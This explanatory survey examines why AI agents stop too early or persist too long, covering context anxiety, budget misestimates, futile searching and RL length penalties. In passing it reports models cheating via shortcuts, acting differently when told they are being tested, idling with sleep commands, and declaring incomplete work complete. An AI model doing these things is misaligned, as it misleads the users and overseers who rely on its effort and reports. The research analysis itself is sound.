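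One reported figure suggests that early stopping can still be a severe problem in research. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to the system card for Mythos 5.2, the model quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. This is a journalist's summary of the card, and the percentage doesn't explain why the model stopped. The model may have treated an answer without an experiment as enough, or it may have given up because it expected the experiment to fail.

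## Stopping because time, tokens or context seem to be running out

An agent may also stop because it thinks it is running out of time, tokens or context. Agents in the AutoLab runs rarely gave lack of time as their reason for stopping. An agent can misjudge how much of these resources it has left or how much the task still needs. It can also have accurate figures and fail to act on them. The remedy depends on which error caused the stop.

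### The context window

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and these fill an agent's context window as it works. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal AI agent, compares the window to working memory because every round of reasoning, action and result adds to it. When the window is nearly full, many harnesses compact it by replacing the older part with a summary so that the agent can continue.

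Even large context windows fill up in ordinary use. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a four-hour workshop on Claude Code, which has a million-token window with Claude Opus 4.6. The harness compacted the context at least once for 32 of the 37 active participants, and three participants ran out of context completely.

An agent often has only a rough estimate of how much context is left. A model doesn't keep a reliable count of the tokens it has read, so it has to guess unless the harness displays one. Compaction also replaces the text that used up the space with a summary. The limit itself varies because developers can offer the same model with different window sizes, and a harness may compact well before the window is full. Time is even harder to judge. As *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out, a model observes tokens, not elapsed time, so it needs a clock or a timestamp to determine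 how long it has been working.

### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In autumn 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed that as Claude Sonnet 4.5 approached its context limit, it began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions to finish (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of space when plenty remained. Its estimates of the tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name is not evidence that the model feels anything.

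Suppose an agent has a window of 200,000 tokens, uses 5,000 for each working step and needs 20,000 to write up its results. It should start writing after 36 steps, when 20,000 tokens remain. Now suppose its estimate of the remaining space is always half the true figure. After 32 steps, 40,000 tokens remain, but the agent estimates 20,000 and starts writing four steps early. If each of those steps had a 10% chance of gaining 15 points, the agent loses 6 points on average, before subtracting anything for the tokens the steps would have used.

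If an agent needs W tokens to finish and thinks it has only a fraction f of the tokens it really has left, it will wrap up with W/f tokens remaining. For example, an agent that needs 20,000 tokens to finish and thinks it has only a quarter of its real remaining space would stop with 80,000 tokens left, after 24 steps instead of 36.

Cognition worked around this by switching on a version of the model with a million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally. This could work because, after 200,000 tokens, an agent that underestimates its remaining space by half would still think it had 400,000 left, far more than it needs for the write-up in the example. The workaround is also the best evidence that a mistaken belief caused the shortcuts, because it changed how much space the model appeared to have without letting it use more than 200,000 tokens. Nolan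 gives no figures for how often the shortcuts occurred before or after.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own tests, and compaction alone did not fix it. Its engineers had to use context resets, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. Resets use extra tokens and time, and the new agent depends on the quality of those notes.

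### Later models

When Anthropic moved to Claude Opus 4.5, the engineer running the project found that the new model had "largely removed that behavior", so the engineer dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying the behaviour was gone and calling the resets "dead weight". Neither account includes measurements. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research recalls telling Claude Fable 5 not to stop until he woke up, and finding it still making progress eight hours later. This customer story was written to promote the model and doesn't mention context limits.

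Results were more mixed in a November 2026 test. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for compacting their own context. The harness displayed how full the context window was and sent a warning near the limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually compacted their context after the first warning, while Claude Opus 5.5 usually acknowledged the warning and gave its final answer.

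Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 5.5 was right that space was running out. It could have freed more with the compaction tool, but it used the tool in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other models. With small context windows, it also scored lower than when the harness compacted for it. Its early answers probably explain some of that gap. The harness's fallback, which deleted the oldest material when a request was too long, may also have contributed.

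Devoto and colleagues also use "context anxiety" for a milder habit, compacting while there is still plenty of space. They told the models to consider compacting only once the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, and with a 128,000-token window, Kimi typically first compacted when the window was 29% full instead of 84%, and Opus 5.5 when it was 16% full. An agent that compacts early keeps working, but it may lose details it needs later. In windows of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness managed the context, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no comparable change.

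### Misjudging what the task needs

The agent in the example would also stop after 32 steps if it knew it had 40,000 tokens left but thought the write-up would take all of them. An observer who saw only the stop couldn't tell whether the agent had misjudged how many tokens it had left or how many the write-up needed. To find out, researchers have to ask agents for their estimates of both.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and twelve disks take 4,095. The researchers gave the puzzle to six models, mostly from 2025, with enough tokens for every version. They used a panel of language models to find reasoning in which a model described the task as too long or beyond its capacity.

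Such statements appeared in 73% of the failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% of those by DeepSeek R1, but in only 11% of those by Sonnet 4.5, the model that made context anxiety well known. The models answered these puzzles in one go, so the low rate is weak evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in a long agent run as its context window fills up.

After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had taken. Models that had worried about running out of space overestimated by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. For the same model and puzzle size, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when the model had worried about space. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate the work. That is plausible, but the models made these estimates after they had finished or given up, so the results don't show whether the overestimate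 came before the decision to give up.

Reducing the worry also doesn't guarantee a solution. The researchers trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no worry. On seven-disk puzzles, the share of attempts showing signs of worry fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. Most of those puzzles seem to have been too hard for the model anyway.

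*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models partway through longer tasks how much more of their budget they would need to finish. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require web-style search, software bugs from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse whose stock the agent manages for 24 weeks. Each model first did the task with no budget constraint. The researchers then replayed the recording to the same model one turn at a time and told it what it had spent so far. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound on what it still needed, or declare the task impossible. The budget was in tokens in most settings, but in the warehouse it covered money, time and storage space.

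The estimates were poor. Among successful runs, the best result was Gemini's in the warehouse, where its range contained the true figure 50% of the time. Being good at a task doesn't seem to make a model good at predicting what the task will take. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 fixed the most bugs but its range was right only 30% of the time, while GPT-5.2 Instant fixed the fewest of the four commercial models and was right 44% of the time.

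In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Lin and colleagues call this underestimating the remaining budget, but it has the opposite effect to the underestimate Cognition found in Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much space it had, which makes an agent stop too soon, whereas underestimating the work ahead makes an agent carry on too long. If the agent in the example thought its write-up would take 10,000 tokens instead of 20,000, it would work for 38 steps and run out of space halfway through the write-up.

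When researchers questioned the models partway through runs that later succeeded, the models rarely said the task was impossible. They did so in between 2.2% (Opus 4.7) and 6.6% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of their answers, though a single wrong answer could end a run. Stopping every run at the first "impossible" would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points and saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs.

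Forecasts of time tend to err in the other direction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, collected 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and asked three agents how many minutes each task would take them. They then timed separate runs of the same tasks with no time limit:

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
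| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times |

The two studies' findings are compatible because they come from different models and different kinds of estimate. In one, models estimated minutes before starting work, and in the other they mostly estimated tokens while working. Neither study gives much reason to trust an agent that stops because it predicts it will run out of time or tokens before finishing.

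### Having the figures and not using them

An agent that can check a clock doesn't need a good forecast to work for a set time. In their main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents, all of which could read the time, to work on each task "for a full" period, ranging from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, with the longest period typically 16 times the shortest.

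Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in only 4%. Fable usually ran over on the shortest requests. On the longest, it stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the requested time. When the researchers asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Swapping Astra's and Fable's harnesses changed this only a little, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

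Fable appears to stop when it considers the task done, whatever period the user has asked for, rather than because it loses track of time. The researchers also asked the agents how long finished runs on 23 of the tasks had taken. With timestamps and other clues in view, Fable's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.4. When it had to work for a requested period, the time it took was typically off by a factor of 2.9. It followed requested times much more closely on open-ended work such as optimisation, where it worked roughly 8 times as long when asked to work 16 times as long. This may be why its successor, Fable 5.2, used over 80% of the time it had on Cole and colleagues' engineering tasks.

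These runs ended earlier than the user had asked, but many gave up no worthwhile gain by stopping. On nearly two-thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same whether it was asked to work for the longest time or the shortest. In one exception, a computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

An agent may also fill the time without working. Of 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, 14 included a command to sleep after the agent appeared to have finished. In another 74, the agent spent the end of the run checking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

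Showing agents their remaining budget doesn't stop them from exceeding it. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to process, far too many to send to a language model one at a time. The agents had 10 hours and 5 million tokens to build something that needed less computation, such as a small program or model. They could check their remaining time and tokens at any moment, and were told that the harness would end the run at either limit.

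The researchers ran ten models twice on each of three tasks. In 21 of the 60 runs, the agent used up its tokens and the harness ended the run. Eight of those 21 runs had not produced the required file of answers. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it needed to watch the budget, then launched a script that sent thousands of items to a language model, and soon ran out of tokens. It apparently hadn't worked out how much of the budget the script would use.

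In the other 39 runs, the agent itself marked the task complete, sometimes far too early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did this often. On a task with about 2.6 million items, it opened the input file and got the first 49 lines, followed by a notice that the output had been cut off. It concluded that there were only 49 items, answered those and marked the task complete.

Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs that had exhausted their tokens. They still stated the limit but no longer enforced it. Some average scores rose sharply:

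| Model and task | With the limit | Limit lifted | Compared with answering items one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | Better |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | 86% of that score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% of that score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 | 49% of that score |

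On the detection task, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some of the improvement may be luck, since the researchers repeated only the runs that had hit the limit, and each average covers two runs. Without the limit, 47 of the 60 runs still scored clearly below what the same model achieved by answering items one at a time, compared with 48 before. Many of the weak results came from agents that had stopped by choice. Flash-Lite had 99% of its tokens left when it declared its 49 answers complete, so a larger budget would not have helped.

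## Giving up on hard tasks and persisting with hopeless ones

An agent with plenty of time and tokens left may stop because it expects to fail, and it stops too early if it has underestimated its chances. Agents also make the opposite error and keep trying an approach that has plainly stopped working.

### Quick exits from hard arithmetic

In November 2026 Goodhart Labs, which builds tests that tempt agents to cheat, gave mental arithmetic problems to Claude Fable 5.2. In 17 runs the model had a shortcut available but didn't use it. Twelve of those runs ended within three minutes, compared with 6 of the 19 runs that had no shortcut. The model worked for a mean of 3.9 minutes when it left a shortcut unused and 12.3 minutes when there was none. The shortcut made no difference on easy problems.

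The samples are small. If the shortcut had no effect, chance would produce a gap this wide in the number of quick endings about 4% of the time. The timings also don't show what the model believed when it stopped.

The difference between easy and hard problems is a clue, though. On an easy problem, the model soon finds the answer honestly, so the shortcut doesn't matter. On a hard one, it can cheat, keep calculating or give up. A visible shortcut may suggest to the model that nobody expects it to solve the problem by calculation, or that the real test is whether it will cheat. Either way, stopping honestly after a brief attempt could seem good enough.

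Some evidence suggests that Fable 5.2 responds to signs that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used an environment that tempts models to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher, who works at Goodhart Labs, calls the work very tentative, and it measured cheating rather than working time. A more direct check would be to add the same line to arithmetic runs that have no shortcut and see whether they get shorter.

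Fable 5.2 doesn't generally finish tasks quickly. According to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026), it took an average of 45 minutes per task on the nine sets of tests in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Something about the arithmetic problems probably shortened those runs, rather than a fixed limit on effort.

### Less thinking on harder puzzles

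Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens as a rough measure of effort. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, did this with four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to move disks between pegs (the Tower of Hanoi), swap red and blue checkers along a line, ferry people across a river, or rearrange stacks of blocks. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each level of difficulty, and gave Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

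As the puzzles got harder, the models at first used more reasoning tokens. Near the point where their accuracy fell to zero, they began to use fewer, although they were well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues read this as a limit on how far reasoning effort can grow with difficulty.

The models also wasted effort when they did use their tokens. On simple puzzles, they often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On puzzles they failed, they often fixed on an early wrong answer and spent their remaining tokens on it.

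The question is whether the models gave up because they would have failed or failed because they gave up.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, argues for the second reading. It cites a Tower of Hanoi answer in which a model stopped listing moves with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The model had apparently understood the pattern and chosen not to write out every move.

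Lawsen also estimates how long a full answer would be. At about 10 tokens per move, the list grows like this:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect list if each token is right 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

A list of moves for at most 12 disks fits into 64,000 tokens. But most of the models collapsed at fewer than 9 disks, where the list would have filled less than a tenth of that allowance. Lawsen concludes that the models may be bad at judging how much they can write, and so stop too soon. Igbinedion and colleagues later found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 expressed concern about length in most of its failures on the same puzzle, which supports Lawsen's conclusion.

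The last column suggests a possible justification for giving up. A single wrong move makes the answer wrong, and a long list leaves many chances for one, so a model that expected to make a mistake would have some reason not to attempt the full list. The odds depend heavily on accuracy. At 99.9% per token, the chance of a perfect 8-disk list drops from 77% to 8%. Lawsen rejects this kind of calculation as an account of what models can do, because it assumes that they can't notice their limits and adapt.

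To test whether models understood the puzzle without making them write out every move, Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their answers were very accurate and took under 5,000 tokens, whereas a written list would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory and still be unable to carry out the moves. Still, the result shows that a model that abandons the list may have a much shorter way to reach the goal.

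The reply's clearest point is that some of the river puzzles Shojaee and colleagues used, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, have no solution. A short attempt at one of these can't count as giving up too early. The other three puzzles don't have this flaw. Lawsen's explanation of the Hanoi results fits the short answers better than it fits the short thinking that came before them. A model that had already decided not to write the full list of moves might well think less too, but neither paper tests this.

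Later models can increase their effort steadily, at least on problems they can solve. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 simple problems of growing size, such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a string. The model was almost always right, and its thinking grew in proportion to the size of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the symbol problem fell to about 75% on the larger cases. GPT-5.2's accuracy never came close to collapsing in these tests, so they can't show whether the model would cut its effort just before a collapse.

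The mismatch between effort and difficulty also appears outside Apple's puzzles. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, found that models tend to think too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones. Accuracy usually rises as models think longer, up to a point, and then falls.

Part of that fall could reflect difficulty, since a model that is struggling will often think for longer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) avoided this problem by setting the length of thinking directly, on questions about what other people know and believe. Qwen3-8B scored 0.706 when its thinking was cut off at 1,500 tokens, which was higher than its scores with no thinking and with no cut-off. The best cut-off varied with the model and the set of questions.

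### Searching a source that no longer works

The opposite error, persisting with a hopeless task, is easiest to see when a tool fails without an error message. A search tool with a broken index may still return text, but none of it helps. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 got only useless results and called each one irrelevant. At the sixth step it recalled a fact about someone called Barlow that was relevant to the question, but it kept searching until its budget ran out.

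Zhang and colleagues built a setting where they controlled such failures. Each question required two facts and came with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. The agent had eight actions in total, and could use each one to search, look up a keyword or submit an answer. To break the source, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions.

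In some runs the source failed for good. In others it recovered after one, two or three useless results, broke down partway through, or worked throughout. An agent that always left after the first bad result would therefore lose answers from sources about to recover, while one that never left would waste all its actions on sources that would not recover.

After each result, the researchers used a copy of the conversation to ask the model whether the result had been useful. This exchange stayed out of the original conversation, so it couldn't influence what the agent did next. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the models also recognised a paragraph that held a needed fact 77% to 98% of the time, so they weren't simply calling everything useless. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B was only 57%.

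After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292 questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284, but when the harness forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the 284. The smaller open models knew less and were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered then, but at most 7% of the time if they continued.

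An agent might recognise that its results are useless but continue because it expects the next one to be better. To test this, the researchers also asked each of the small models to estimate its chance of success if it continued and if it answered at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated what it would gain by continuing. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 moments when its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

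The basic instructions left out the limit on actions and the fact that an unanswered question would count as wrong, which partly explains why the agents kept searching instead of guessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried adding this information.

### Comparing stops at the same step

Judging these attempts requires knowing what made an agent stop, which success rates can't show. Suppose one agent answers after five useless results in a row, and another always answers on its sixth action. If the source is broken from the start, both answer on their sixth action. A longer run of failures also means more steps taken, so an agent that only counts its steps will look as if it is responding to the failures.

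The time-matched contrast removes this confusion by comparing agents at the same step. Thakral and Tô used the same idea when they compared only cab trips that ended at about the same point in a shift. The contrast is

Δ is the agent's chance of answering when every result so far was judged useless, minus its chance of answering when the latest result was judged useless but an earlier one was judged useful.

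If an agent that has seen five results answers 40% of the time when all five were useless and 10% of the time when only the second was useful, Δ is +0.30. An agent that decides only by elapsed time or the deadline answers equally often in both cases, so its Δ is zero. Zhang and colleagues pooled the comparison over decisions after three to six results and excluded the final action because it is the last chance to answer.

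A negative Δ is harder to interpret, because an agent that found something useful earlier may have a good reason to answer. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each further useless result separately from the effect of earlier useful ones. For the three smaller models, another useless result lowered the probability of stopping by one or two percentage points. If the agents had been acting on their judgments, that probability should have risen.

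The table gives Δ for the four open models under each set of instructions. In the last row, the harness makes the decision.

| What the researchers added | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission, the budget and a countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
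| Permission and a written rule to answer after five useless results | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| The budget and a price for each search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not run |
| A rule that the harness enforces | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission made Qwen3-8B answer sooner but did not improve its timing. On questions where the source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. Letting Qwen3-32B think at length before each action had a similar effect. It answered from memory on 97% of questions with a broken source, up from 11%, but it also quit too soon on 47% of questions where the source would have recovered after two failures.

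Agents sometimes kept using a failing tool even when they had a working alternative. When Zhang and colleagues added a slower backup search tool, the two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result. By its fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup on only 17% of questions, and its success rate fell from 50% when the main tool worked to 5%.

### Waiting for the deadline

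Telling the agents about the budget got the three smaller models to answer, but mostly at the last moment. With a broken source, between 51% and 79% of their answers came on the eighth and final action.

Zhang and colleagues then doubled the budget to sixteen actions. The agents typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They searched the broken source roughly twice as many times and got no more answers right. If they had been waiting for enough evidence that the source was broken, they would have answered at about the same point as before.

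Qwen3-32B was less tied to the deadline. It answered around its sixth action, and only one step later when the budget doubled. But its Δ of zero means it stopped based on time rather than the run of useless results, and it still made 46% more tool calls for no gain.

Waiting for the deadline didn't hurt the scores, since searches carried no penalty in this setting and the agent could still answer at the end. Averaged across all source types, Qwen2.5-7B got 33% of questions right when it knew the budget, compared with 19% when it didn't. However, the extra searches would cost money for a user who pays for each one.

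### Making the harness stop the search

In the last row of the table, the harness counts how many times in a row the agent gives the verdict "useless". After five, it removes the search tools, so the agent can only answer. This guarantees a positive Δ, so a better test is whether the agents perform better.

Success across all source types rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the budget doubled, the agents answered at the same point as before. The pattern held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. On the fact-checking task, the rule added 13 to 20 points for the smaller models, partly because a blind guess is right half the time.

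Part of the improvement came from making agents answer at all. Zhang and colleagues checked this by giving the rule random verdicts with the same share of "useless" as the model's. The model's real verdicts beat the random ones by 2.1 points of a 2.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B, but by only 1.1 points of a 4.5-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B. A crude program that counted words shared between the question and the result did about as well as the model's own verdicts, so recognising a useless result wasn't the difficult part.

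The number five also suits these sources, which either recovered after at most three failures or never recovered. In a further test, the source recovered after five failures, just as the rule took effect, and the rule cut success by about 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. A developer would have to choose the number from experience with the real tool. Real tools also fail in subtler ways, such as returning stale or partly correct results. When the researchers used useless paragraphs on the right topic, the agents recognized fewer of them as useless but still rarely stopped after five.

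Most of these models are small or old. Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable of them, was the only one that partly followed the evidence without prompting, and it answered 69 of 100 questions that had a broken source. The enforced rule still raised its success on those questions from 40% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues did not test Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap between judging and acting may be narrower in current models.

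### Why persistence isn't always the cure

An agent can misjudge its situation, or judge it correctly and fail to act on that judgment. A model that abandons an 8-disk puzzle because the answer seems too long has probably misjudged the work, and encouragement to continue might help it. The search agents had judged correctly but didn't act on it, and doubling their budget didn't help.

Outside the laboratory, pushing an agent to continue can help or hurt, even with the same agent and the same problem. In *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem*, Azam had coding agents design a fibre-optic network, using a built-in command that keeps them working towards a goal. The command sometimes gave "a bad idea more time to mature" and sometimes led to a better solution.

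## How training moves the stopping point

An agent's general stopping habits come from its training, while commands and harness rules act on one run at a time. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning on whole runs, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the model's behaviour in high-scoring runs more likely.

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set-up for a small coding agent. The agent made eight attempts at each task, and hidden tests graded the finished code. The training process compared each attempt's score with the average of the eight. If four attempts passed, each pass would count as about +1 and each failure as about −1, and that number would apply to everything the model wrote in that attempt. The message that ended a passing attempt therefore got as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug.

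### Pass-or-fail grades

Many coding tasks used in training are graded pass or fail, so a run that stops as soon as the code passes scores the same as one that goes on to make the code faster or easier to read. The extra work cannot raise the score and sometimes breaks code that already passed, so on average this kind of training slightly favours stopping. An agent could carry the habit over to open-ended tasks, where more work would raise the score. That would fit the AutoLab recordings, in which agents tended to stop soon after handing in work. But Zheng and colleagues did not change any model's training, so the link between training and early stopping is an inference.

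A pass-or-fail grade doesn't explain why an agent would stop before its work is good enough to pass. An agent that can't see the tests is rarely certain of passing, and another check would improve its chances. If extra time carries no penalty, the agent should keep checking for as long as that helps.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared agents trained with rewards only for exactly right answers to agents trained with partial credit. The exact-answer agents ran out of turns or gave no readable answer in 22.8% of runs, versus 12.7% for agents given partial credit and 5.0% for those also rewarded for correct formatting. Partial credit may help because it makes almost any answer better than none.

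Rewards that depend on individual tool calls can move the stopping point much further. *ASTRA* (2026) trained the same starting model on the same data and changed only the reward. When the reward counted how many sub-tasks the agent solved and ignored wasted tool calls, the number of turns rose rapidly until training collapsed. When it counted only how many of the agent's calls were useful, the number of turns dropped sharply. A reward that combined the two kept the number of turns stable.

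*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) found the same runaway behaviour with chemistry questions that needed 3.15 tool calls on average. Without a penalty for unnecessary calls, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, and 97% of its runs used up the budget without an answer. With the penalty, it stayed within 0.1 of the right number of calls and always finished. These two experiments are the clearest evidence that training can set the stopping point, because the researchers changed the reward and the length of the runs changed with it.

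### The arithmetic of a length penalty

Long runs are expensive to train on and to sell, so developers often deduct something for length. If p(n) is the chance of passing after n steps and c is the deduction per step, then on average

reward = p(n) − cn.

Another step increases the expected reward as long as it raises p(n) by more than c. This is the same rule of weighing a step's gain against its penalty, except that the developer sets the penalty during training.

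Suppose each step has a 10% chance of solving a task that is still unsolved, and the agent can't tell whether it has succeeded. Then the chance that the task is solved within n steps is p(n) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and each step adds less to that chance than the one before.

| Deduction per step | Best number of steps | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The whole budget | Close to 100% with a long budget |
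| 0.005 | 29 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 22 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 16 | 81% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 52% |

With a deduction of 0.02, the best policy is to stop after 16 steps, when the chance of failure is still almost one in five. A user who would have accepted ten more steps will think the agent stopped early, although it did what its training favoured.

The same deduction has a harsher effect on hard tasks. If each step has only a 2% chance of success, 35 steps are still worth taking with a deduction of 0.01. At 0.02, even the first step isn't worth taking. An agent that recognises a task as hard would then do best to give up immediately. This is one way training could produce the quick exits described in the previous section.

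Penalizing length only in successful runs avoids much of this problem. A failed run then scores zero at any length, so giving up early doesn't raise the score. With a deduction of 0.02 applied this way, the best number of steps on the hard task rises from zero to 22.

Kim and colleagues use a penalty of this kind. A successful run earns the full reward up to N tokens, and after that it earns

1 − α ln(n/N),

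where n is now the number of tokens the agent has written and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the length costs the same amount, so a token late in a long run costs less than an early one.

### What penalties do in practice

A penalty that is always on can make an agent worse as well as quicker. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained an agent to judge code. In a comparison run, an always-on penalty cut the median number of turns from 10 to 7 and the median response from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, but it also lowered the agent's success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%. A developer might accept losing three points of success to use a quarter fewer tokens, a choice the user doesn't get to make.

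The same project settled on a more selective penalty. It applies only to long attempts that score at least 0.9 out of 1, and only when at least a quarter of the attempts at that task share the top score. Rare successes on hard tasks are therefore not penalized. Of two training runs that continued from the same point, the one with this penalty produced shorter responses and avoided a late drop in average reward.

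*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared ways of adjusting a run's grade for its length. Subtracting a length penalty from the grade lowered task performance at every penalty strength tested, but multiplying the grade by a length factor did not. With pass-or-fail grades, multiplication leaves a failed run at zero whatever its length, so it has the same advantage as penalizing length only in successful runs.

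Some of the lost accuracy may come from the training method rather than from the shorter answers. *DLER* (2025) studied the simplest length penalty, which cuts answers off at a fixed length. Tighter limits made the rewards for a given question vary more, which biased the adjustments to the model. Standardising rewards across a batch of questions, instead of one question at a time, made training more stable and recovered the accuracy.

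Shorter runs can also come with better results. Kim and colleagues introduced their penalty in the third of five rounds of training, and found that it limited the growth in tokens without noticeably harming performance. In a harness the agent had not trained with, it averaged 87.1 turns after training, down from 100.5 before, and hit the turn limit in 9.8% of runs instead of 31.6%. Its success rate rose from 43.8% to 56.4%. These figures reflect all five rounds, so they don't show the effect of the penalty alone.

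Premature endings made up only 7% of the trained agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified. But in the rare failures after about 80 steps, the agent almost always submitted a patch it had acknowledged was incomplete, often after judging the task too hard.

### Runs that hit the limit

Training runs also have a maximum length, and developers must decide how to grade a run that reaches it. If they count it as a failure, extra steps carry no penalty unless the run reaches the limit. An agent that can't predict how long its run will be would do best to stop well short of the limit, and it might keep that habit when a user allows a longer run. No experiment here tests whether the habit carries over.

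*DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, replaces the sudden penalty with one that rises linearly as an answer nears the limit. If the limit is 20,000 tokens and the penalty starts 4,000 tokens before it, an answer of 16,000 tokens loses nothing, one of 18,000 loses half a point, and one of 20,000 loses a full point.

Developers can also leave the cut-off runs out of training, so that the model isn't penalised for sound but long reasoning. But this removes the pressure to finish. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that doing this increased the share of overlong answers. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why this can happen with coding agents. Many of their longest runs are repetitive loops, and an agent that never loses reward for looping doesn't learn to stop.

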